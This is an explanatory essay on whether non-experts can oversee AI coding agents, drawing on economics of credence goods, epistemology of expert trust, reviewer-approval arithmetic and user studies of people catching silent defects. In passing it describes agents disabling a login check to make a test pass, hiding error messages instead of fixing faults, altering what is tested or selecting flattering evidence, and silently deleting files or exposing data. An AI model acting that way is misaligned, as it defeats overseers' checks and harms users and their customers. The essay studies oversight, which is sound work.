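# Can non-experts oversee AI agents, or must trusted experts check the work?

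## What overseeing an agent involves, and who does it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as running code or changing files. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the work to the user, an agent does the work and returns a result, such as a program, a cleaned-up spreadsheet or a repaired website. Overseeing an agent means setting its task, watching or checking its work, and being able to correct or stop it.

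Coding agents began as tools for programmers, who can read what an agent has written, but many newer users cannot. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About a fifth were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people with no programming background were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Labels like "knowledge worker" can reflect what people use an agent for rather than their background, though. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), for instance, sorts Codex users by the kind of request each made most often, so a former engineer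 who mostly asks for memos would count as a non-developer.

Here, a non-expert is someone who could not do the technical work they delegate to an agent and lacks the training to inspect it directly. When a non-expert uses an agent, the questions are who can detect the agent's errors and whose approval of the work other people will accept.

### From user to supervisor

Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants a refund tool, a page where her staff can look up an order and return the customer's money. She cannot program, so she describes the page to a coding agent, gives it access to the shop's code and goes off to pack parcels.

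The agent then works in a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it. The program combines the owner's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text to the model. The model then produces either a message for the owner or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. In the shop's case, the model might read the existing code, write a first version of the page, run it, get an error, change the code and run it again. The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of another tool request, by which point it may have made hundreds of requests.

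The owner reads that closing message, but it is often the least important part of what the agent produced. Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. A line such as "the refund page is ready" means that the loop has ended, but it is not evidence that the page is any good.

The loop can correct many mistakes without her. Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes Anthropic's description of agents getting "ground truth" from their surroundings at each step, for example from the result of running code. But this works only for mistakes that show up in that feedback. If a page crashes, the model gets an error and tries again. Nothing in the loop prompts another attempt when a page runs smoothly but shows customers' addresses to strangers, unless the model happens to test for that fault.

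The owner wanted a refund page and now supervises a software project. With a chatbot, she would have steered each step by typing another prompt. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes the new form of control as granting authority, adjusting constraints, interrupting bad paths and auditing the final state. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) stress in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a user who delegates a task also hands over considerable discretion about how to do it, because a short request in ordinary language leaves most of the method open. The agent interprets the request, chooses the actions and writes the report on them.

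### Five jobs, and the knowledge each one takes

Thomas Sheridan, writing about the supervision of machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, divided the supervisor's role into five functions: plan the task, teach the machine the plan, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn for the next time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The scheme needs some adjustment because Sheridan's machines largely executed goals or instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent works out much of the method itself, as Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Work Behind Delegation*. Its supervisor may therefore have to judge a plan she did not write. Sheridan's functions also leave out what she owes other people if the result does harm. For the user of an agent, oversight divides more usefully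 into saying what is wanted, approving a plan, watching the work, checking the result and taking responsibility for it.

These jobs require different kinds of knowledge. Technical expertise is knowledge of how to do the work, such as programming or statistics. Domain expertise is knowledge of the problem behind the work, such as accounting or marketing. The shop owner has plenty of domain expertise but no technical expertise.

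Specifying what an agent should do mostly takes knowledge of the domain. The owner knows that the shop takes returns for thirty days and refunds postage only on faulty goods, and a programmer would have to ask her for those rules. She may also realise that she needs partial refunds only after seeing a first version. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), oversight serves to bring in the user's context, preferences and expertise, and to adapt the work as requirements change, as well as to fix errors.

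A complete request would also include technical constraints, which the owner does not know how to specify. A human developer would take it for granted that strangers must not be able to read customers' addresses. Baum and colleagues argue that delegation between people relies on shared training and conversation, and that a supervisor can rely on neither with an agent, so she has to state her standards explicitly beforehand. The owner cannot ask for a safeguard she has never heard of. A capable model will often add it unasked, but she has no direct way to tell whether it did.

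Approving a plan takes both kinds of expertise. If the plan has the page refunding postage on every order, the owner will strike that out. But she won't understand a line proposing an "endpoint" that returns each order together with its customer record, though her customers' privacy may depend on it. Agents also stop during the work to ask permission for particular steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this blurs the line between user and overseer. To approve such steps well, they argue, a person has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, but the owner can click "approve" without doing so.

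Watching an agent work mostly takes technical skill. A non-expert might well notice that the agent has started redesigning the checkout page, and stop it, but would not notice that it had switched off a login check to get a test running. Even for an expert, though, close watching defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Baum and colleagues add that attention drifts over time and odd events start to look familiar. They would therefore put more of the supervisor's effort into setting instructions and limits beforehand, including when the agent must stop and hand over, and into inspecting the work afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how professional developers already spread their oversight across the time before, during and after a task.

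Checking the result also requires both kinds of expertise, and it is the job that a non-expert can most easily leave half done while believing it is finished.

The owner must answer for the result, however much or little she knows. Baum and colleagues defend a demanding version of this idea, "strict moral answerability", in which the person who deployed the agent owes an explanation to those it harmed even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This is a moral claim and does not settle who pays damages. Technical expertise still matters here, because it helps the owner explain what happened. If customers' records leak, few customers would accept "the agent said it was finished" as an explanation.

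Tasks differ in how much of each kind of oversight they need. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* proposes direct instruction for short actions that the user can reverse, supervised delegation for medium-risk, multi-step work, and greater autonomy for well-specified procedures with strong verification and a way to roll changes back. Being able to undo mistakes especially helps non-experts, who may discover them late. According to Nolan, Anthropic added protection against deletion to Cowork, its agent for non-coders, after a user accidentally removed files.

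### What the shop owner can and cannot see

When the agent finishes, the shop owner looks up a test order, clicks "refund" and sees the money arrive on her own card. This is a visible outcome, meaning a result the overseer can observe by using the product. It is real evidence that the tool works, because the tool has passed the test she cares about most, and she needed no help to run that test.

A hidden property is a feature of the work that ordinary use does not reveal. One example is whether the page exposes customer records. Suppose anyone who changes the order number in the page's web address can read another customer's name, address and purchases. The owner could issue a thousand refunds and never find out. Another example is whether the shop's backup works. The shop may copy its order database every night into a file that nobody can restore, and nothing will seem wrong until the database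 fails.

Hidden properties are often fine. The danger is a silent defect, an error that produces no failed test, error message or visibly wrong result. The exposed records are one example. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention software fixes that pass their tests but don't work, and agents' mistakes that enter software already in use unnoticed. The risks that Mitchell and colleagues list include agents that silently edit or delete files, or make private data public.

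Whether a defect is silent depends partly on which tests someone has thought to run. If a programmer requests another customer's order without logging in and gets it, the defect becomes obvious within a minute. The owner could run the same test, which needs only a browser, but she wouldn't think to try it unless somebody told her to.

Visible outcomes can also mislead, but here the shop's owner has an advantage that technical expertise does not replace. A programmer who watches a refund go through can read the amount on the screen but may not realise that it wrongly includes the postage, because only someone who knows the shop's rules will see the mistake.

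So a working refund is weaker evidence than it seems. Eisele (2026), in *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, makes a similar point using the repair of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Confirming that a change worked is only part of deciding whether to trust an agent. The decision also depends on what the person knows about the task, how far the damage from a mistake would spread, whether recovery is possible and who else relies on the system. If the owner had built a tool to sort her own holiday photographs, she could reasonably check only the visible outcome. With the refund tool, her customers bear much of the risk, and they have not agreed to it.

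### Three ways to delegate oversight

The owner has delegated building the tool, but someone still has to oversee the work. She can give that job to a non-expert, a trusted expert or reviewing agents.

She could leave the checking to a non-expert, either herself or her shop manager. This costs little, and both know the refund rules and will use the page every day. They can test visible outcomes thoroughly, but for hidden properties they depend on reports from others, including the agent whose work they are checking.

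A trusted expert, such as a freelance developer, can read the code and knows where records tend to leak. The developer will charge for the work and will need the owner to explain the refund rules. The owner also has to trust the developer, because she can't judge the review any better than she could judge the agent's code. She relies on the developer's qualifications or a previous client's recommendation.

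A reviewing agent is an AI agent that checks another agent's work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to running agents on repeated tasks, recommends using a second agent for code review, which it says is less biased because it starts with fresh context. Park and colleagues report that some developers already have other agents do part of their supervision. A reviewing agent appeals to the shop owner because it can inspect code that she cannot read and costs far less than a developer. But she has to set its task and interpret its findings. If it lists eleven problems, she must decide which of them matter, or tell the first agent to fix them all and hope that works.

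She can also combine these arrangements. A reviewing agent might search the code for faults, a developer might look only at the parts that handle customer records, and the owner might test the refund rules herself.

Any such arrangement has to find errors and may also have to satisfy other people, and it can do one without the other. Suppose a reviewing agent finds the exposed records and the first agent closes the gap. The tool is safer, but the company that handles the shop's card payments might still insist on a developer's sign-off, so that a named person is accountable for approving it. Or suppose a developer glances at the code, misses the fault and signs off. The payment company is satisfied, but anyone who edits a web address can still open the records. Researchers can study detection by planting known errors and counting how many a checker finds. That count is weak evidence of acceptance,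 which depends on whom people trust, what checks they will pay for and whose signature institutions demand.

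## When someone can judge work they could not do

The shop owner could not have written the refund tool, but she easily found out that it sent a refund. People often judge work they could not do. Someone who cannot solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. If checking is generally that much easier than doing, non-experts could supervise an agent far more skilled than they are.

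*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation can be safe even when people do not understand how an agent works, provided they can verify what it produced. For example, biologists can confirm a predicted protein structure without knowing how the model arrived at it. The paper contrasts this with "shaky" verification, where people can make something long before they can check it. Chemists synthesised the drug thalidomide, for instance, before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

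Software seems to be one of the easier kinds of work to check. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) lists programming and mathematics as fields where checking is relatively easy, and healthcare as one where it may take expert knowledge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good check: it tracks the truth, it takes much less effort than doing the work, and a system trained to pass it cannot learn to pass with false claims. The paper counts running a program among the few checks that qualify. But running a program shows only what it did with the inputs someone tried, and the owner tried only one order.

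An expert who wants to know more can read the code, though *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. That comparison applies to people who could have written the script. The owner can't read the code at all, so what she can judge depends on the tests she can run from outside.

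### Where checking gets hard

According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), checks work best on structured records such as database fields and transaction receipts, while a goal like "treat this person fairly" does not reduce to any single check. A business owner can look up whether a refund left her account, but she has no comparable way to confirm that strangers cannot get at her customers' records, because each failed attempt to break in rules out only one way in.

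Other tests measure a proxy, something that usually accompanies the goal but can occur without it. If the owner asks the agent to remove an error message, it might fix the fault or only hide the message, and her screen would look the same either way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that an agent can also change the thing under test, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful.

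The flaws in a proxy for quality matter more when we select hard for a high score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulated picking the best of 4,096 candidates using a score that correlated 0.5 with true quality. This gave about half the improvement that a perfect score would have. The paper also cites a worse result from Gao and colleagues (2023), who kept optimising against a fixed learned score and found that it went on rising after the quality it was meant to measure had started to fall.

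Omissions are probably the hardest faults for a non-expert to find. The owner can see a wrong postage charge on the screen, but to notice a missing login check she would need a list of what should be there. Much of an expert's knowledge consists of such lists, and a list is easier to pass on than the skill behind it. Once someone has written down "restore last night's backup on a spare computer and open ten orders", the owner can probably do it herself, or at least watch someone do it.

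### Goods the buyer cannot judge

Buyers had this problem long before AI agents existed. The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which she can judge only by using them. A chair is roughly a search good, and a restaurant meal is roughly an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Their typical example was repair work.

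In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) describe what can go wrong when the seller also decides what the buyer needs. The seller may do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment), or charge for work never done. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap is consistent with knowledge protecting buyers from overtreatment, though doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways.

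Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, as Dulleck et al. explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Under one definition, the buyer does not know what she needs but can observe how well the result serves her. Under the other, she knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it, as with organic food. The refund tool involves both problems. The owner does not know whether her page needs an elaborate permissions system. She also wants a working backup but can't tell whether she has one.

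In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, markets can keep experts honest under certain conditions, one of which is that the buyer can verify which treatment she received or the seller is liable for treatment that falls short. However, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that verifiable treatment often failed to sustain trade in earlier experiments. In the paper's own simulated markets, where language models played both buyers and sellers, no buyer approached an expert when treatment was verifiable but sellers were not liable. The buyers could see what an expert had done but expected a 50% chance that it would be too little. Simulated buyers are weak evidence about people, but an agent's owner has the same difficulty with its activity log. She may see every command the agent ran and still not know whether those commands were enough.

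AI agents are only partly comparable to dishonest mechanics, because an agent may leave out a safeguard even when it gains nothing by doing so. Remedies that remove a motive to cheat would not help in that case. They matter more for the freelance developer, who may earn more if he recommends rewriting the whole page.

### Relying on someone else's reasons

When the owner hires that developer, she accepts a conclusion but cannot check the reasons for it. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is rational. He holds that if one person has good reasons to believe that another has good reasons for a claim, then the first has good reasons to believe it too, even if she could never understand the evidence. Experts depend on each other in the same way, as in his example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained.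 It is therefore sometimes rational not to think for oneself. A patient facing conflicting medical opinions, for example, should not read up on the problem and then diagnose himself.

Hardwig thinks a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi disputes this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. The disagreement makes little difference to the owner, because either way her confidence should depend on her reasons for trusting the developer.

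For agents, the more important part of the argument is that a chain of reliance has to end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose the developer approves the refund page after skimming a reviewing agent's summary, and the summary only repeats the first agent's statement that access controls work. The owner now has several approvals, but nobody has tested the controls by trying to open another customer's order.

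She also has to pick the right person to rely on. Hardwig concedes that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. She can ask other experts about the developer, but then she is relying on those experts.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of these sources apply better than others to AI agents.

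Arguments help an owner least when she cannot judge their claims herself, which is also when she most needs help. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot assess its truth and exoteric if she can, and much of an expert's case is esoteric. The novice may still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, which a well-coached witness can also give.

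That warning applies more strongly to a language model, which can argue fluently for a wrong answer. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users' accounts of AI legal advice, most accounts did not mention checking the advice, though some users may have checked without saying so. The advice seemed credible because of its form. The owner can still use the exoteric parts of an agent's explanation, such as any statement about her own refund rules. A debate between two models would be closer to the situation Goldman describes, and researchers have tested such debates.

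The owner can easily put the same question to several models, as a minority of the Reddit users did. The value of their agreement depends on whether the second opinion could have differed for the right reasons. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is reliable, a thousand followers add nothing to his word, because they would have agreed with him had he been wrong. Models that learned from similar material may also tend to agree when they are wrong, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

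An agent has no degree or licence. The nearest equivalents are benchmark scores and published evaluations, which help in choosing an agent but describe its performance on other tasks. An expert can also vouch for a particular piece of work. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which students relied on an "expert-verified" label on AI study materials instead of checking the materials systematically, and their trust was in a tutor they knew. The paper warns that such a label can stay in use after careful checking has stopped, for instance if the volume of material grows faster than the time for reviewing it. It recommends recording who checked what and when, and the owner could ask her developer for the same record.

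A novice can often find out what interests an expert has. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The owner can likewise discount a vendor's praise of its own agent. But she learns little from this about whether this particular page is faulty, so knowing about interests is more useful for choosing a human reviewer.

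Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, because claims that only experts can judge at first can become checkable by anyone later. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone outside on the day can see whether it happens. The owner can track an agent's visible results in the same way, but she can't tell whether its backups work unless she tries restoring them. The record may also go out of date, because a model update can change the character of the output, as *Verified, not generated* notes.

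*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* raises doubts about whether novices who assess experts' reliability will dependably reach better-justified judgments. Goldman himself calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". But the shop owner's problem is narrower than settling a scientific controversy, because she can commission tests of exactly what worries her.

### What an approval is worth

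Suppose she has found a reviewer, who approves the page. How far that should reassure her depends on three quantities. Let d be the share of jobs that contain a serious defect, s the share of defective jobs the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound jobs the reviewer wrongly rejects. Approved work then consists of missed defects, d(1 − s), and sound work that passes, (1 − d)(1 − f). The chance that an approved job is defective is

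d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

As a made-up example, suppose 100 of 1,000 jobs are defective (d = 0.1) and the reviewer never rejects sound work (f = 0). If the reviewer catches 17% of the defective jobs, 83 of them pass along with 900 sound ones, so 8.4% of approved jobs are defective. A reviewer who catches 57% lowers that share to 4.6%. Without review it would be 10%, so the weaker reviewer's approval adds very little assurance. Detection rates measured in experiments depend heavily on the task and the reviewer.

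False alarms also matter. If a reviewer rejects sound and defective jobs equally often, 10% of the jobs he approves will still be defective, however many he rejects. Improving the agent can do more than improving the reviewer. If only one job in 100 were defective, 0.8% of the jobs the weak reviewer approved would be defective, mostly because the agent made fewer mistakes.

A second reviewer helps if he catches defects that the first one missed. If each catches 57% of defective jobs and their misses are unrelated, the second finds 57% of the 43 that got past the first, and about 2% of the work that both approve is defective. If he misses the same defects as the first, all 43 get past him too and the defective share stays at 4.6%.

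Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Among jobs the first reviewer has approved, the second reviewer's approval is further evidence that a job is sound only if he is more likely to approve a sound job than a defective one. Even if he doesn't copy the first reviewer and approves only 40% of those jobs, his approval adds nothing if he approves sound and defective ones at the same rate.

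A reviewing agent that starts with a fresh context is less likely to adopt the first agent's assumptions. But *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own agent system, warns that this is not enough, because a reviewer that solves the whole problem again can introduce a second chain of errors. The system therefore gives the reviewer a specific claim to test, with the supporting evidence and the requirement the work must meet. Even then, two agents running on the same model could have the same gaps in their knowledge.

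The formula can also be used to decide when an expert is worth paying for. Let L be the loss if a defect gets through. The expected loss after a review is d(1 − s)L, so a better reviewer reduces it by d × (gain in s) × L, and is worth hiring if that saving exceeds the extra cost. If, again for illustration, d = 0.1 and the gain in s is 0.4, the saving is 0.04 × L, so the loss must exceed 25 times the extra cost. If the developer charges $400 more than the owner's own check would cost her, he is worth hiring when a defect would do more than $10,000 of damage, which a leak of customer records might well do but a misaligned button would not.

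This leaves out the cost of false alarms and assumes that someone fixes every defect the reviewer finds. It also requires an estimate of d and s, which the owner may be unable to make. And much of the loss would fall on her customers, so if she counts only her own share, she will buy too little checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar conflict between workers and their employers. In its model, a tiny difference in how well workers can check may sharply change how much they delegate and verify. Workers who check poorly may rationally delegate too much and check less, which harms the employer, even if the workers have no bias.

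### Questioning the agent directly

The owner could also question the agent until she is satisfied. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) examines when this would give her good reason to accept its answer. In an interactive proof, an idea from computer science, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest. The verifier relies on checks that a false claim will probably fail, however clever the prover's replies are.

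One such check applies to matrix multiplication. Suppose an agent claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. This takes much less arithmetic than redoing the whole multiplication. If C is wrong, the results will match at most half the time, so a wrong table has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten checks, each with a new random column.

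That assumes the verifier makes no mistakes, and people do. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two bounds for each round. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim survives a round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

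If q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, for example, this comes to 0.55. Over five rounds the bounds multiply, so a false claim has at most about a 5% chance of passing them all. But one failed check is enough to reject a claim, so each round also adds a chance of rejecting a true one by mistake. Even if the agent always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Repetition therefore works best when each check is simple enough for the person to get right almost every time.

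A conference schedule shows how quickly the number of checks can grow. An agent claims that its ten-session schedule has no conflicts, which means it meets 100 requirements about speakers, rooms and times. If the organiser checks one at random, she may have only a one in 100 chance of hitting a violation. With c = 0.9, she needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. If only a fifth of her checks are random and the rest follow the conversation, she needs 1,663. The example allows her 20. She would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

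Most users' conversations with agents break the assumptions behind these guarantees. The organiser draws at random from a complete list of requirements written before the questioning starts. The shop owner has no such list and asks about whatever occurs to her or whatever the agent has just mentioned. If "strangers cannot open orders" is not among her requirements, no number of rounds will test it. The claim and the records also have to stay fixed, so if the agent revises the page halfway through, the review must start again. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their guarantees may not extend to claims about how a program behaves on every input, and many security claims are of that kind.

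Nobody yet knows c for real people either. In the paper's simulations, the verifier was a second language model that asked free-form questions instead of running prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On 513 harder questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

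## Experiments on whether people notice an agent's mistakes

Experiments in which people look for known faults in an agent's work estimate a reviewer's catch rate (s in the formula for what an approval is worth), but only for the faults tested. They can't be used to estimate how often agents make such faults, because the researchers planted or selected them.

### Stated errors and missing steps

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people much like the shop owner. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month, but had never worked in programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a fictional television company. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran the code, but participants saw only a plain-language account of its methods and results. The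 researchers checked these accounts against the code and corrected them where necessary. Most users of agents do not have this safeguard.

Participants also had good reason to look for faults. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it, and the three best performers would earn a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

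Even so, they caught no flaw consistently. Many flaws turned up in only one person's answers, and nobody noticed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Lack of technical training was only part of the problem. When the task was to maximise sales, for example, the model considered only levels of advertising and other factors that the company had already tried. Nobody objected, though people don't need statistics to ask what would happen if the company spent more than before. Participants could also handle some technical material, since nearly three-quarters of the 79 flaws they found involved it.

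The ten participants were better at spotting the model's errors than its omissions. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and five participants noticed that the model had tested only $1,000. Another was to explain why sales peaked on certain dates. Most participants didn't notice that the model's analysis left out holidays, although their effect on sales is well known in marketing. When the task was to add factors that might help predict sales, no participant named a missing factor that the model should have included.

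The likely reason is that a reader can find a stated error by comparing two things on the page, such as the range of prices in the question and the single price in the method. To notice that the holidays were missing, the marketers had to remember them with nothing on the page to prompt them. An expert's list of what should be there would help, but these participants already knew about holidays. Virk and Liu think the underlying problem is that they failed to apply that knowledge while reading about statistical methods. Similarly, the shop owner might read an agent's account of its refund rules without remembering the customers who send back only half an order.

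In a second survey, 18 new participants read versions that set out the model's method in clear steps. This helped with the single-price flaw, which eight of nine people now caught. But only four of nine caught it when each step also came with two alternative methods, meant to help readers imagine other choices. On four other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help people find more flaws, though the extra flaws they found had little to do with the alternatives. The groups had only nine or ten people, so chance could explain much of this.

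Llama 3.1 is also an old model, and a current one would probably avoid many of these flaws, but the model's age matters less for whether people notice the flaws that remain. The lack of an expert group is a bigger limitation, because Virk and Liu's results do not show whether data scientists would have done better with the same explanations.

### What technical skill adds

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same coding agent and half an hour to work on the same data-science task. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on participants' own ratings of their data-science experience and skills.

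The task, taken from a real hiring test, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions pointed this out. Working on its own, the agent made up the missing labels and then predicted them, which is circular. It might, for instance, label everyone who works long hours as a leaver and then "predict" leaving from working hours. The accuracy of such a model comes out at about 90% or more, but only because it is measured against labels that the agent created with its own rule.

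Two of the eight experts realised that their model was circular, but no novice did. On questions about how the work had been done, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. However, three experts scored zero, including one who had handed the job to several agents at once and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

The experts' extra care also slowed them down. Only two of the eight finished a working analysis with example results, compared with six of the twelve novices. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding. A manager who judged the work by how finished it looked would have preferred their notebooks to the one from an expert data scientist who fully understood his analysis but completed only an eighth of it. Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies because they studied only 20 people from one company.

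Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured more directly how well people find errors. Their 36 participants all knew some of the programming language Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks that each required one function, a small piece of code that does one job. In two tasks, the agent's first attempt was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and came with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

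Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. More skilled programmers did better:

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | about 2 of 12 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | about 18 of 46 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | about 8 of 14 | 57.1% |

The counts follow from the percentages and the two silent defects per person, though one result is missing. They show how little evidence there is at each end of the scale. Two more fixed defects would have doubled the beginners' rate. The trend across all 36 people is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041).

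Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who often delegated multi-step tasks checked no more thoroughly and fixed no more defects than people who rarely did. This makes some sense, because someone who misses a silent defect in everyday use may never find out, and so has little chance to learn from it.

Even the beginners could read and write simple scripts, which the shop owner cannot do. She might well do worse than they did, but that is an extrapolation, and it depends on the fault. The fault mattered at least as much as the person looking for it. Nine of twelve people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only one of twelve fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one because it tested for "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A person could find the billing fault by entering a charge and an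 equal refund and checking whether the total came to zero. The shop owner could do that if someone gave her a form for the numbers.

Technical skill improves the odds of finding a hidden fault, but the advanced programmers still missed about six of their fourteen. Knowing the subject can even make people less alert to other risks. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of agents that deceive their users, reports that professionals in a field noticed the danger less often than general users did, apparently because they focused on the quality of the output and trusted the agent's conduct.

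### Where the checking went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rarely relied on the compulsory automatic checks alone. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did something more, such as running the code again or asking the agent about it.

In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they already had or asking the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. Participants did not understand what the evidence meant in five of the 35. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two more tasks by other means.

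Participants most often missed a fault because they never ran a test that could have revealed it, which happened in about half the tasks. For instance, neither rerunning the billing function's supplied example nor testing it with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose the missing refunds. When participants did run a revealing test, they read the result correctly in 30 of 35 cases, so their main difficulty was thinking of what might be wrong.

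The programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, and less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. A non-expert who plans to call in a developer whenever she feels unsure may therefore fail to call one when she needs to. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in the result afterward, but graders did not find their work any more complete or valid.

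The time participants spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking nearly one point higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. It may therefore be more useful for people to ask themselves "did I check this more carefully than usual?" than "am I sure?"

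### Showing people what the agent did

A better view of the agent's work might help people who don't know where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants were all already familiar with agents, and they used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

The first study used the agent's ordinary display, a long log of its steps with screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents have separate ticket prices. As with the missing holidays,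 readers had to think of these gaps themselves.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People rejected 65% of wrong answers when the summary listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but only 39% when it was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so this comparison is rough. People's explanations for their decisions are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but that is weak evidence that the agent did each step correctly. For example, a flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price.

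For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four.

The new display barely changed their accuracy. They judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, a difference of two answers out of 48. Going by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from right answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the old display.

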